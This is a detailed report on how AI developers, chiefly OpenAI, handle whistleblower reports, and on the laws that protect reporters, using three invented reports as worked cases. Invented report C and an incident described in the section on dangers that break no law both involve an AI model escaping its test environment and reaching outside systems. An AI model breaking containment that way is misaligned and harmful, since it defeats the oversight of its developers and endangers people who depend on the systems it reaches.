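# Whistleblower and Violation Reporting Channels at AI Developers

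## What a reporting channel is, and what general law protects

A reporting channel is an arrangement through which people who work for an organisation can report wrongdoing or danger to someone with the power to act on it. Banks, hospitals and manufacturers have run such channels for decades, mostly for fraud, harassment and breaches of safety rules. Companies that develop artificial intelligence run them too, and their channels also cover whether the company tests its models and limits their dangers as it has publicly said it would. Several large developers have published a safety framework, a set of rules for testing models and managing severe risks. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can see whether the company follows its framework, while outsiders mostly have to trust that it does.

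An employee can raise a concern through an internal channel, such as a manager, a compliance team or an anonymous hotline. They can also make an external report to a public authority, such as an attorney general, a regulator or a legislature, or a public disclosure to the press or the public at large. Companies have good reason to prefer internal reports, which let them fix a problem before it does harm or reaches the press, but they can go too far and require approval before employees report externally. In 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, charged Guggenheim Securities over a compliance manual that barred employees from contacting any regulator without the legal or compliance department's approval, although the firm's code of conduct allowed them to report violations to the government. The SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024)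 lists the case as an example of a breach of Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation.

### One report in three versions

Policies and laws on reporting are easier to compare when applied to a single case, so this section uses an invented one. A large AI developer in San Francisco has published a safety framework, and someone who works on its models writes a report.

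Report A comes from an evaluation engineer, an employee whose job is to measure what the models can do:

> In our safety framework, we promise the public that we test every new model before release for how much it would help someone make a biological weapon. We released the new model on Monday without running that test, and I have the logs that show it.

Report B has the same text, but its author is a red-teamer, someone the developer pays to attack its models and find their weaknesses. He is self-employed and works under a contract for services.

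Report C comes from the engineer again:

> We have run every test we promised in the framework, and I know of no law or company rule that we have broken. But in my runs the new model keeps finding ways out of its closed test environment. If we release it, I believe it could break into computers that people's safety depends on, such as a hospital's. I cannot say how many people it would hurt.

### From intake to the board

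Suppose the engineer sends report A inside the company. She must first decide whom to tell, and a bad choice can stop the report from going any further. Her manager may be the person who skipped the test. Or he may be innocent but mistake her report for casual conversation about work, in which case nobody writes it down and the company has no record of it.

She also has to decide whether to give her name. If she reports confidentially, the recipient knows who she is but must not tell anyone, whereas an anonymous report hides her identity from the recipient too. Anonymity is safer when she distrusts the recipient, but in a small technical team it protects her less than it seems to. If only four people can open the test logs, a report that quotes the logs has four possible authors. Anonymity also makes the later stages harder, because an investigator cannot question someone she cannot reach.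 A hotline that passes messages both ways without revealing the sender solves that problem.

Next, the recipient acknowledges receipt of the report. Without this acknowledgement, the engineer cannot tell a slow investigation from a lost message, and she has no dated proof that she reported before anything bad happened to her. Employers also use "acknowledgement" to mean an employee's confirmation that they received a notice of whistleblower rights. One such notice, CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, which a California state university gives its staff, explains who counts as an employee and what a whistleblower is. A signed acknowledgement of this second kind does not show that a company responds to reports.

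Someone then sorts the report into a category, which usually determines who handles it and how fast. Report A could be classed as a breach of the safety framework, a possible violation of law, a gap in quality control or a quarrel between colleagues. The last two categories are dangerous because a company has little reason to tell its board about either. Report C is even harder to categorize, and its reporter would have nothing to enter on an intake form that required her to name the rule that someone broke.

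Assigning an investigator is harder at AI developers than in most industries, because the investigator should be independent of the people under investigation and also understand the evidence. A compliance lawyer is independent but may be unable to read an evaluation log. The people who can read it probably work on the evaluation team or on the team that wanted the release. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA*, a guide for lawyers who advise AI developers, recommends training human resources, compliance and technical staff to recognise reportable risks. This training helps staff recognise risks, but it does not make them independent of the colleagues they would investigate.

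Fact-finding means securing the logs, interviewing whoever approved the release and establishing whether the test was skipped, postponed or run under another name. CEB advises developers to document each complaint, investigate it, adopt remedies and decide whether the law requires the company to notify the authorities. Both sides need records, and the reporter can suddenly lose access to hers. In a case the SEC brought in 2022, an employee had raised concerns that his company was overstating its number of paying customers. A co-founder cut off his access to the company's computer systems, and someone then used passwords saved on his work laptop to get into his personal email and file-storage accounts. An engineer in the same position would lose access to the logs that support her report.

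When the investigation ends, the company should tell the reporter what it found and did. It may have good reasons to withhold some details, such as the privacy of a disciplined colleague. But if it says only "we have looked into it", she cannot judge whether it has dealt with the problem or buried it, and so whether to go to a public authority. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, LawAI, a research group that works on AI law, values regular updates to the reporter because an employee who finds the company's response insufficient can then take the matter further.

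The last stage is a report to the board of directors, the only people in the company who can overrule its executives. LawAI regards regular board reports as a check on the channel. Their effectiveness depends on who writes them and how much they contain. Directors could not learn about a skipped weapons test from a table that lists only "safety concerns: 3 received, 3 closed", and the executive who approves the table may also have approved the release.

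### The law before any AI statute

Even a well-run channel is created by the company, so a reporter who loses her job needs legal protection that the company cannot withdraw. In almost every US state, employment is at will by default, which means that an employer may dismiss an employee at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or a law prohibits that particular reason. Whistleblower statutes prohibit dismissal for some reasons, but to use one, a dismissed reporter has to show that it covers a person in her position, the subject of her report and the recipient she chose.

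The general statute for staff in California is section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which FindLaw, a legal reference site, reproduces. It covers any employee in any industry. An employer may not retaliate against an employee, for instance by dismissing or demoting her, because she disclosed a violation to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over her, or to another employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It also may not punish her for refusing to take part in a violation, or because it believes she has reported one or may do so. The protection applies even if reporting is part of her job duties. This matters to an evaluation engineer, whose job is to report test results, because a company could otherwise argue that report A was only routine work.

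Some of the remedies are weak and others are fairly strong. The civil penalty is at most $10,000 per employee for each violation. LawAI doubts that this would deter a company with revenue above $500 million, though a reporter's own suit for damages might. A reporter who wins can recover attorney's fees. The rules of proof also favour her. *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's guide to Californian employment law, notes that the state's supreme court settled in 2022, in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes*, that section 1102.6 of the Labor Code governs these claims. Under that section, the employee must show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

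Section 1102.5 is narrow in its subject matter. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that her information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. This is an objective standard, so she needs grounds that would persuade a sensible person in her position, even if she turns out to be mistaken. Company policies often require good faith instead, which means honest belief, although some define it to require reasonable belief as well. LawAI found both standards in SB 53, California's 2025 statute on frontier AI. Under that statute, an employee may use the internal channel in good faith but lack the reasonable cause she would need for a retaliation claim.

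A reporter who misunderstands the law can still be protected. In a case summarised by Horvitz & Levy, a California law firm, an employee had complained of unequal pay under a law without realising that it covers only differences by sex, race or ethnicity. A jury found for the employee, but the trial judge set the verdict aside, reasoning that a misunderstanding of the law could not support the claim. The appeal court reversed the judge, holding that a reasonable belief that the employer broke the law was enough.

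That ruling gives limited help to the person who wrote report A. A safety framework is a company's own document, and before SB 53, breaking a promise in it violated no AI statute. She would therefore have needed some other law that applied, perhaps one against deceiving customers or investors, and reasonable grounds for thinking that the company had violated it, though she did not have to be right.

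The person who wrote report B has weaker protection. Section 1102.5 protects employees, and LawAI reads it as excluding contractors, even though frontier developers often rely on contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations. Some contractors could try two arguments for coverage, but neither is certain to succeed and neither is open to a self-employed tester on a short contract. LawAI thinks that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could try to persuade a court that he is really an employee. The statute's definition of "employer" also includes a "client employer", broadly a business that gets its workers through a labour contractor, so a red-teamer on a staffing agency's payroll may have a claim against the developer as well as the agency.

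### Investors and trade secrets

Federal law gives some AI staff substantial protection for reporting fraud, especially fraud against investors. The whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, reproduced in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, covers companies with registered securities (in practice, mostly listed companies) and their consolidated subsidiaries. It protects an employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or fraud against shareholders. She can report to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, or a supervisor or investigator inside the company. If the company retaliates, she has 180 days to complain to the Secretary of Labor, and she can win reinstatement and back pay with interest. An arbitration clause she signed before the dispute cannot prevent her from taking her claim to court.

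Staff at Google and Meta have had this protection all along because their parent companies have been publicly traded for many years. It did not cover staff at privately held developers. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so under the wording of the statute its employees should now have the protection too.

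The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more money on stricter terms. A whistleblower who wins can get double back pay, but the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that an internal report alone does not qualify. The SEC now requires her to have reported to it in writing before the retaliation. An engineer who tells her manager, is fired and only then writes to the SEC has no Dodd-Frank retaliation claim over that dismissal, though at a listed company she may well have a Sarbanes-Oxley one. A Dodd-Frank report must concern the securities laws, whereas the wording of Sarbanes-Oxley also covers mail, wire and bank fraud whose victims are not investors. As written, Report A does not mention misleading investors, but it could qualify if the developer had told them that it runs the weapons test on every model and the engineer reasonably believed that the statement misled them.

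Test logs used as evidence are likely to contain trade secrets, and section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating trade-secret confidentiality. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 partly fills this gap. Its immunity provision, printed in GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, protects people from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must give notice of this immunity in any agreement on confidential information, including agreements with contractors and consultants. The person who wrote report B can therefore show his logs to an official investigating a suspected violation without being liable under trade-secret law. But the immunity does not stop the developer from ending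 his contract, and it does not protect anyone who obtained the documents by unlawful access.

### Dangers that break no law

All of these protections depend on a suspected violation, and report C contains none. Its author has told the company in writing that she knows of no broken rule. Section 1102.5 therefore does not protect her, the securities statutes do not apply, and she cannot count on the trade-secret immunity even if she shows her results to the right official. Strangely, an engineer who is right that a model will hurt people, and that no law forbids releasing it, has none of the protection given to an engineer who reasonably but wrongly thinks her employer has broken the law.

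In July 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who had seen that risk beforehand and warned a government body. They conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected her. They are arguing for new legislation, but the text of the statutes supports their conclusion, and an employee who could not name a violation would probably not have been protected.

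One argument for protecting only reports of illegal conduct is that a court can compare such a report with a statute. Experts disagree about the danger of an unreleased model, and an employer might fear that any technical dispute would become a protected disclosure. American law already accepts that difficulty for government employees. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, the federal Whistleblower Protection Act has for decades covered warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from those employees. A federal civil servant who tested the same model and sent report C to her superiors could invoke it. The engineer in San Francisco would need a law like New York's, which covers warnings of public danger in private companies, or the federal bill on AI whistleblowers. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026)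 described that bill on 5 November as still pending.

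## OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

An employee with no statutory protection can still resign and criticise the company in public, unless a contract forbids it. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign such a contract. Vox revealed the practice on 17 May (quoted in Willison, 2024). The agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for life, and admitting that it existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign it or broke its terms could lose all their vested equity.

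Such a non-disparagement clause goes further than ordinary confidentiality, which only stops people from revealing information. If the engineer who wrote report C had left OpenAI and signed, she would have broken the agreement by telling a newspaper that she thought the company was careless, even if she revealed no confidential information. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee kept quiet because she was content or because she had signed.

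Equity is part-ownership of the company, which staff receive as part of their pay. It vests, or becomes theirs, on a schedule set out in their contracts. In a second report, on 22 May, Vox (2024) explained that OpenAI employees often got most of their expected pay as equity, and that they assumed the company could not take back vested equity, just as it could not take back salary it had already paid. Employees who signed the exit agreement promised lifelong silence and received nothing new in return, only keeping what they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer in California, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

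Company documents obtained by Vox show how OpenAI pressured departing staff to sign its exit agreements. A termination letter told staff to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested equity. In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer, and OpenAI resisted requests for an extension. When one man refused to sign and sought legal advice, the company told him that without a signature he could not take part in future tender offers, in which a private company lets staff sell their shares. OpenAI could truthfully have said that it had not taken back his equity, but he might never have been able to sell it.

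### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, was among those who refused. In a New York Times story, he recalled urging Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in 2023 to "pivot to safety". He said that Altman claimed to agree, but that not much changed.

Kokotajlo also described a joint OpenAI-Microsoft safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. He said he had been told that Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Some OpenAI staff believed this version contained GPT-4, which had not yet been released. When the board found out, he said, it did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft disputed this when the story appeared and said the tests had used no OpenAI model. In both this allegation and report A, a company skips a check it has set for itself.

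Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement because he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI later, though he was not yet sure what he would say. He estimated that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, while TIME puts it at about $2 million. On the online forum LessWrong, he reckoned that it came to about 85% of what his family would have owned if he had signed. His refusal left him free to give opinions, but he could not publish test logs because the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still applied.

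People who leave AI developers often give up money even without such an agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic over the dangers of AI, left two months before his equity would have vested. Anyone who resigns before their equity vests loses it, but OpenAI's exit terms put at risk equity that Kokotajlo had already earned.

### What OpenAI withdrew

Altman apologised the day after the first Vox report. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

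The documents cast doubt on both accounts. Kwon had signed a letter containing the 60-day condition. In April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the holding company that manages OpenAI's equity. Those papers contained the same condition, a power to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero, and complete discretion over who could sell shares. Executives sometimes sign long documents without reading every clause, so the signatures do not prove that Altman knew about the terms. Fortune (2025) covered a later court filing by former employees, one of whom accused Altman of lying to staff about his knowledge of the company's practices.

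According to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI wrote to its former employees on 23 May, promising that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones, unless the promise was mutual, with OpenAI also agreeing not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes those released as "a majority" of past employees. Mutual promises probably come from negotiated departures, so the people still bound by them may include senior staff who know a lot.

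OpenAI was vaguer about share sales. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. OpenAI did not promise to continue this practice, so it kept its discretion.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI staff, and the other two were current or former Google DeepMind staff. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Kokotajlo said the current employees feared retaliation. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

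The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems, have financial reasons to avoid oversight, and have only weak duties to tell governments what they know. They said that until governments oversee these companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but broad confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with the company, which may be the one failing to deal with the problem. They considered ordinary whistleblower protection insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks are not yet regulated. The person who wrote report C is in this position, with a concern about a risk that is not yet regulated.

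They asked companies to commit to four things:

1. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits.
2. They should provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has the right expertise.
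3. They should support open criticism and let current and former employees raise concerns about risks with those same bodies or with the public, provided that trade secrets stay protected.
4. They should not retaliate against current or former employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The request about publishing confidential information is the hardest for a company to accept. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written around December 2025, describes executives' fear that staff would release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. The signatories had tried to address this worry by agreeing that staff should not reveal confidential information unnecessarily, and should use an adequate anonymous process first once one exists. But they proposed no test for deciding when a process has failed, so an employee and her employer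 could easily disagree about whether she was entitled to go to the press. The requests also cover only employees, so they would not help the self-employed red-teamer who wrote report B.

OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate, and pointed to its existing arrangements. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* mentions two of them, an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and the company's safety leaders. OpenAI had announced the committee only the week before, and OpenAI (2026) dates its Integrity Line to April 2024, the month Kokotajlo resigned. Anonymous reports to the hotline still went to the company, while the signatories also wanted a route to regulators and an independent organisation.

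### The complaint to the SEC

That same summer, OpenAI staff or former staff complained to the SEC that the company's contracts were illegal. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter sent to SEC chair Gary Gensler on 1 July 2024 on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers. The letter followed a formal complaint, and the Washington Post made it public in mid-July. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's earlier agreements. They also asked it to review the company's current efforts to comply with the rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024).

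Luskin (2024), in *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*, describes four alleged violations. Luskin worked for Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm representing the whistleblowers, so this is their side of the case. They alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that staff had to keep the agreements themselves confidential and waive the awards that the SEC pays to whistleblowers whose information leads to a successful case. Congress created those awards to encourage reporting, so employees who waive them have less reason to risk their careers by going to the SEC.

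The whistleblowers' lawyers invoked Rule 21F-17, which bans impeding contact with SEC staff and under which the SEC had charged Guggenheim Securities. As quoted by the National Law Review, the rule's forbidden actions include "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement", with an exception for certain information about the legal representation of a client. If OpenAI's contracts did require consent, they closely resembled Guggenheim's compliance manual. Being privately held probably would not have helped OpenAI, because the rule applies to any "person", and a federal court in New York has rejected the argument that the SEC exceeded its authority by writing it so broadly.

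The penalties can be small. In the first case under the rule, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Rule 21F-17 Violations*. Such a sum would be negligible for a company valued at some $80 billion. OpenAI's staff would have gained more from another remedy the whistleblowers requested, an order that companies tell all current and past employees that the improper terms are void. Even with that order, the rule would not have covered a warning like report C, which does not concern a securities violation.

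OpenAI responded, as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Transformer adds that the company insisted its policy had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators. But the complaint was about contracts, which could have barred such disclosures even if the policy allowed them. Outsiders also could not check the policy, because OpenAI had not yet published it.

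Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced the federal AI whistleblower bill in 2025, wrote to Altman on 1 August 2024 to request records (Grassley, 2024). He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms from its agreements and how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023. He also asked how many employees had sought permission to disclose information to federal authorities in that time, and whether OpenAI had granted it. An answer would have shown whether the clause requiring consent, if it existed, was followed in practice. He set a deadline of 15 August, but no reply seems to have become public.

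There is no public report of a penalty or settlement over the complaint. The SEC often closes investigations without an announcement, so the lack of news does not mean it found the contracts lawful.

### What became of the four requests

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and Transformer calls OpenAI the first major AI company to do so. The timing suggests that the dispute over its contracts pushed it to publish. Publication let outsiders compare the company's promises with the letter's four requests, though it was not one of those requests. Around December 2025, Anthropic was about to publish a policy too, while Alphabet and Meta did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would.

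OpenAI has largely met the request on criticism and vested equity, apart from the mutual agreements and its discretion over share sales. It made these concessions voluntarily, but California's SB 53 has since banned contracts that prevent the reports the law protects. Meta, by contrast, enforced an arbitration clause that barred at least one critic, former Facebook policy director Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting the book she had published about the company.

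OpenAI has done less to meet the request for a verifiably anonymous process. The revised policy it announced in January 2026 described an Integrity Line for employees, with the company's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handling reports of possible violations. Certain issues "may" also reach the board's audit committee. Staff have the right to go to government agencies, but OpenAI mentioned no independent organisation that would receive reports and no way for employees to verify that the line hides their identity.

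OpenAI protects employees who raise safety issues internally or report to agencies, and it says it welcomes rigorous debate. Its ban on revealing trade secrets does not by itself conflict with the letter, whose signatories accepted that trade secrets should stay protected. But they also wanted permission to take concerns to the public, and OpenAI's announcement does not give them that permission.

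No developer appears to have agreed not to punish staff who publish confidential information after other processes fail. OpenAI still prohibits current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and cites national security as a reason. If the person who wrote report C used the Integrity Line, heard nothing for months and then gave her test results to a newspaper, OpenAI could still treat the disclosure as a breach of her confidentiality agreement.

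## OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI published a three-page whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. It replaced this with a thirteen-page policy on 12 January 2026 and does not appear to have updated it since. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, agents, interns, the "extended workforce" (people who work at OpenAI but have another primary employer) and anyone else who provides services to the company. It therefore covers the self-employed red-teamer who wrote report B, whom California's general whistleblower statute does not protect. It covers former employees only in the European Union.

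### Misconduct or safety concern

OpenAI divides reports into Misconduct and AI Safety Concerns, and handles the two differently. Misconduct is conduct that breaks the law or company policy, or that endangers health and safety at work. The policy gives examples under twelve headings, most of which would suit any large company: financial misconduct, business records, theft, privacy, corruption, conflicts of interest, employment matters such as harassment, and environment, health and safety. The other four matter most to someone worried about a model: AI safety policy violations, retaliation, security, and confidential information.

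An engineer might use OpenAI's policy to report a safety policy violation or an act of retaliation, but OpenAI could also treat her own conduct as a security or confidentiality violation. Security violations include improper system access, taking internal information out of the company and setting up unapproved communication channels. Confidentiality violations include unauthorised disclosure to third parties, such as leaks to the media. If the engineer sent her logs to an outside safety group, a colleague could report her under the same policy.

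In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knew of no law that protects such disclosures. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that the researchers deny having gone beyond their jobs.

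An AI Safety Concern requires no violation. It is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's products, models or services could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI gives seven examples:

- breaches of the Preparedness Framework
- potentially harmful model outputs, such as biased or misleading ones
- product features that people could use to commit fraud, spread misinformation or invade privacy
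- shortcomings in how OpenAI aligns, red-teams or launches its models
- weak safeguards against risks the company already knows about
- new dangers that arise as models gain capabilities
- poor data governance, monitoring or safety procedures during a rollout

Report C, whose author knows of no broken rule, fits the example about new capabilities almost exactly.

Report A could be classed as either an AI Safety Concern or Misconduct. Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework is an AI Safety Concern, but an intentional violation of company policy on the safe testing of AI is Misconduct. The category therefore depends on why nobody ran the biological weapons test. It is misconduct if a manager skipped the test to meet a launch date, but a safety concern if two teams each thought the other had run it. The engineer's logs show that the test did not happen, but probably not why. Someone therefore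 has to guess at intent before an investigator has looked into it, and if they guess wrong, her report might not get the investigation that would have corrected the mistake.

The engineer can reduce that risk by naming any law, including SB 53, that she thinks the company broke, because a violation of law counts as misconduct even if no one intended it.

### The misconduct procedure

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to a team. Credible allegations of legal or policy violations typically go to Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security. The company may be unable to pursue a report that is too vague. If the allegations are serious enough, it may notify the board's audit committee.

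The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether a violation occurred. The investigator then discusses the findings with partners such as HR before agreeing on the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager." OpenAI tells the reporter when it has resolved the issue and, unless there are extenuating circumstances, gives an update within 30 days of the report. For some kinds of concern, it may also contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether they need support or have suffered retaliation.

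Suppose the engineer files report A on Tuesday, the day after the release, and OpenAI treats it as a misconduct report. By Thursday she should know it has arrived. The next contact she can count on may come 30 days after her report, when the public will have been using the untested model for a month. OpenAI sets no deadline for finishing the investigation and promises no further updates during it, so the investigation could take six months without missing any stated deadline.

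The conflict check helps her if her own manager skipped the test. But it happens before the assignment, and OpenAI does not explain how it chooses the manager who helps settle the outcome. That manager could run the team that wanted the release. OpenAI also may not check on her later. Its examples of cases that may get this follow-up include retaliation, discrimination, harassment and hostile workplaces, but not safety violations. Someone who accuses colleagues of releasing an untested model seems to need the follow-up as much as anyone. Without it, she would have to notice and report any retaliation herself.

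### The safety track

OpenAI prefers staff to discuss AI Safety Concerns through normal business channels, such as research and launch discussions, because the concerns take a lot of context to judge. This is sensible for most concerns, since colleagues who know a model can often fix a problem that a compliance officer would need weeks to understand. Staff who feel uncomfortable with those channels, or who think an issue needs more attention, can go to Compliance or the anonymous Integrity Line at any time.

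Compliance then reviews the concern with subject-matter experts. They assess whether the right people have made, or are making, the decision with enough information. If so, the review can end. If not, they may escalate the concern to senior leadership, to the internal Safety Advisory Group or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It sets no deadline for acknowledging a safety concern, giving an update or finishing the review, and promises only to follow up and tell the reporter when the review has ended.

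The reviewers thus look at who made the decision and what those people knew, not whether the decision was safe. If the executives have not heard that the model in report C keeps escaping from its test environment, a review could get the engineer's results to people able to delay the release. But if the executives have read her results and decided to release the model anyway, the reviewers could close the case correctly under the policy, and the hospital would be in as much danger as before.

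There is a good argument for this arrangement, because experts disagree in good faith about what a new model might do and a compliance officer is badly placed to overrule them. But that does not explain why the policy sets no deadlines. OpenAI could promise to acknowledge a safety concern within two days, or to finish reviewing it before the relevant release, without asking Compliance to settle any scientific dispute.

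The effect of escalation depends on who receives the report. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the Safety Advisory Group as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. The group reviews whether safeguards sufficiently reduce severe risks and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group can request a "deep dive" when it wants more evidence than automated tests provide, such as findings from human red-teamers or outside evaluators. Report C would be a good reason to request one.

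The Safety and Security Committee has more power. It oversees major model releases and, according to OpenAI (2025), can delay one until the safety concerns are resolved. It could therefore stop a release that the executives had already approved. But the policy gives the engineer no direct route to the committee, so she depends on Compliance to pass her concern on. The power to delay releases is also of little use for report A, because that model is already out.

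The Preparedness Framework and the policy are also hard to reconcile. In the framework, OpenAI invites any employee to report potential violations through the Raising Concerns Policy, and promises to "track and appropriately investigate" them and to take corrective action if a report is confirmed. But the later policy lists noncompliance with the framework as its first example of an AI Safety Concern, the kind of report that gets no formal investigation. Perhaps OpenAI considers an informal review appropriate, or means to treat serious breaches as misconduct. If Compliance classed report A as a safety concern, the person who filed it could cite the framework and ask for an investigation.

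The framework also lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. The engineer could use this summary to find out whether the group knew that the weapons test was missing.

Since 16 September 2026, any OpenAI employee has also been able to flag "misalignment" through a dedicated internal procedure, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The term means behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams investigate and decide whether to tell the public. They aim to publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve, but complex cases have no fixed timetable. OpenAI introduced the procedure after criticism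 of how it disclosed incidents. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* notes that the company had acknowledged some incidents only after third parties reported them.

Report C is a good candidate for this procedure, since a model that keeps leaving its test environment is ignoring a safety constraint. But it would probably count as a complex case, and the time limits apply to publication, not to answering the employee. Report A would not qualify, because the failure was by people, not the model.

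### Anonymity and retaliation

The Integrity Line takes spoken and written reports, and Compliance can use it to exchange messages with someone who stays anonymous. OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that would identify the sender, but the content of a report can still reveal who made it.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) prohibited staff from trying to identify anyone who reported anonymously through the Integrity Line. The 2026 version has no such ban. It promises to respect requests for anonymity and to share information only with people who need it, which is weaker protection against a manager who wants to find out who made a report.

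OpenAI's broad promise against retaliation covers dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities, harassment, and subtler treatment such as deliberately isolating someone. It does not cover honest feedback or performance management. That exception is hard to avoid, since reporting a concern should not exempt anyone from an ordinary appraisal, but a manager could retaliate with a bad appraisal and call it performance management.

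This protection requires good faith, which OpenAI defines as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs further attention. The definition is stricter than honest belief alone, but it helps the person making report C. She needs reasonable grounds for thinking that the danger deserves attention, but she does not have to suspect a violation, as she would under section 1102.5. The policy also denies protection to people who knowingly make false reports. It is less clear about someone who sincerely holds an unreasonable belief.

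OpenAI's policy makes the same promise to the red-teamer who wrote report B, so OpenAI would break it by ending his contract because he reported the skipped test. But he may be unable to enforce that promise. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports staff who raise concerns at AI developers, reviewed the new text on 27 January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns that an internal policy creates no legally enforceable rights unless the company explicitly grants them and does not disclaim them in employment contracts. OpenAI's policy contains no such binding language. A statute may protect the engineer, but the red-teamer may have only the policy to rely on.

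The Information reports that OpenAI and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

### Reports outside the company

OpenAI encourages staff to report internally, but its policy lets them go to an outside authority at any time without notifying the company first. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against staff who act in good faith. The authorities include the SEC, the federal agencies for employment discrimination and labour relations, Congress, and any other public body that enforces laws or has legal authority to receive reports. OpenAI also points staff to the California attorney general's whistleblower hotline for breaches of SB 53 and for potentially catastrophic safety issues.

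This is clearer than the 2024 wording, which did not mention legislatures and said only that OpenAI did not prohibit reports to agencies. It also answers part of the 2024 complaint to the SEC. OpenAI would find it awkward to enforce a contract requiring its consent to such reports after publicly telling staff that they do not need to notify it.

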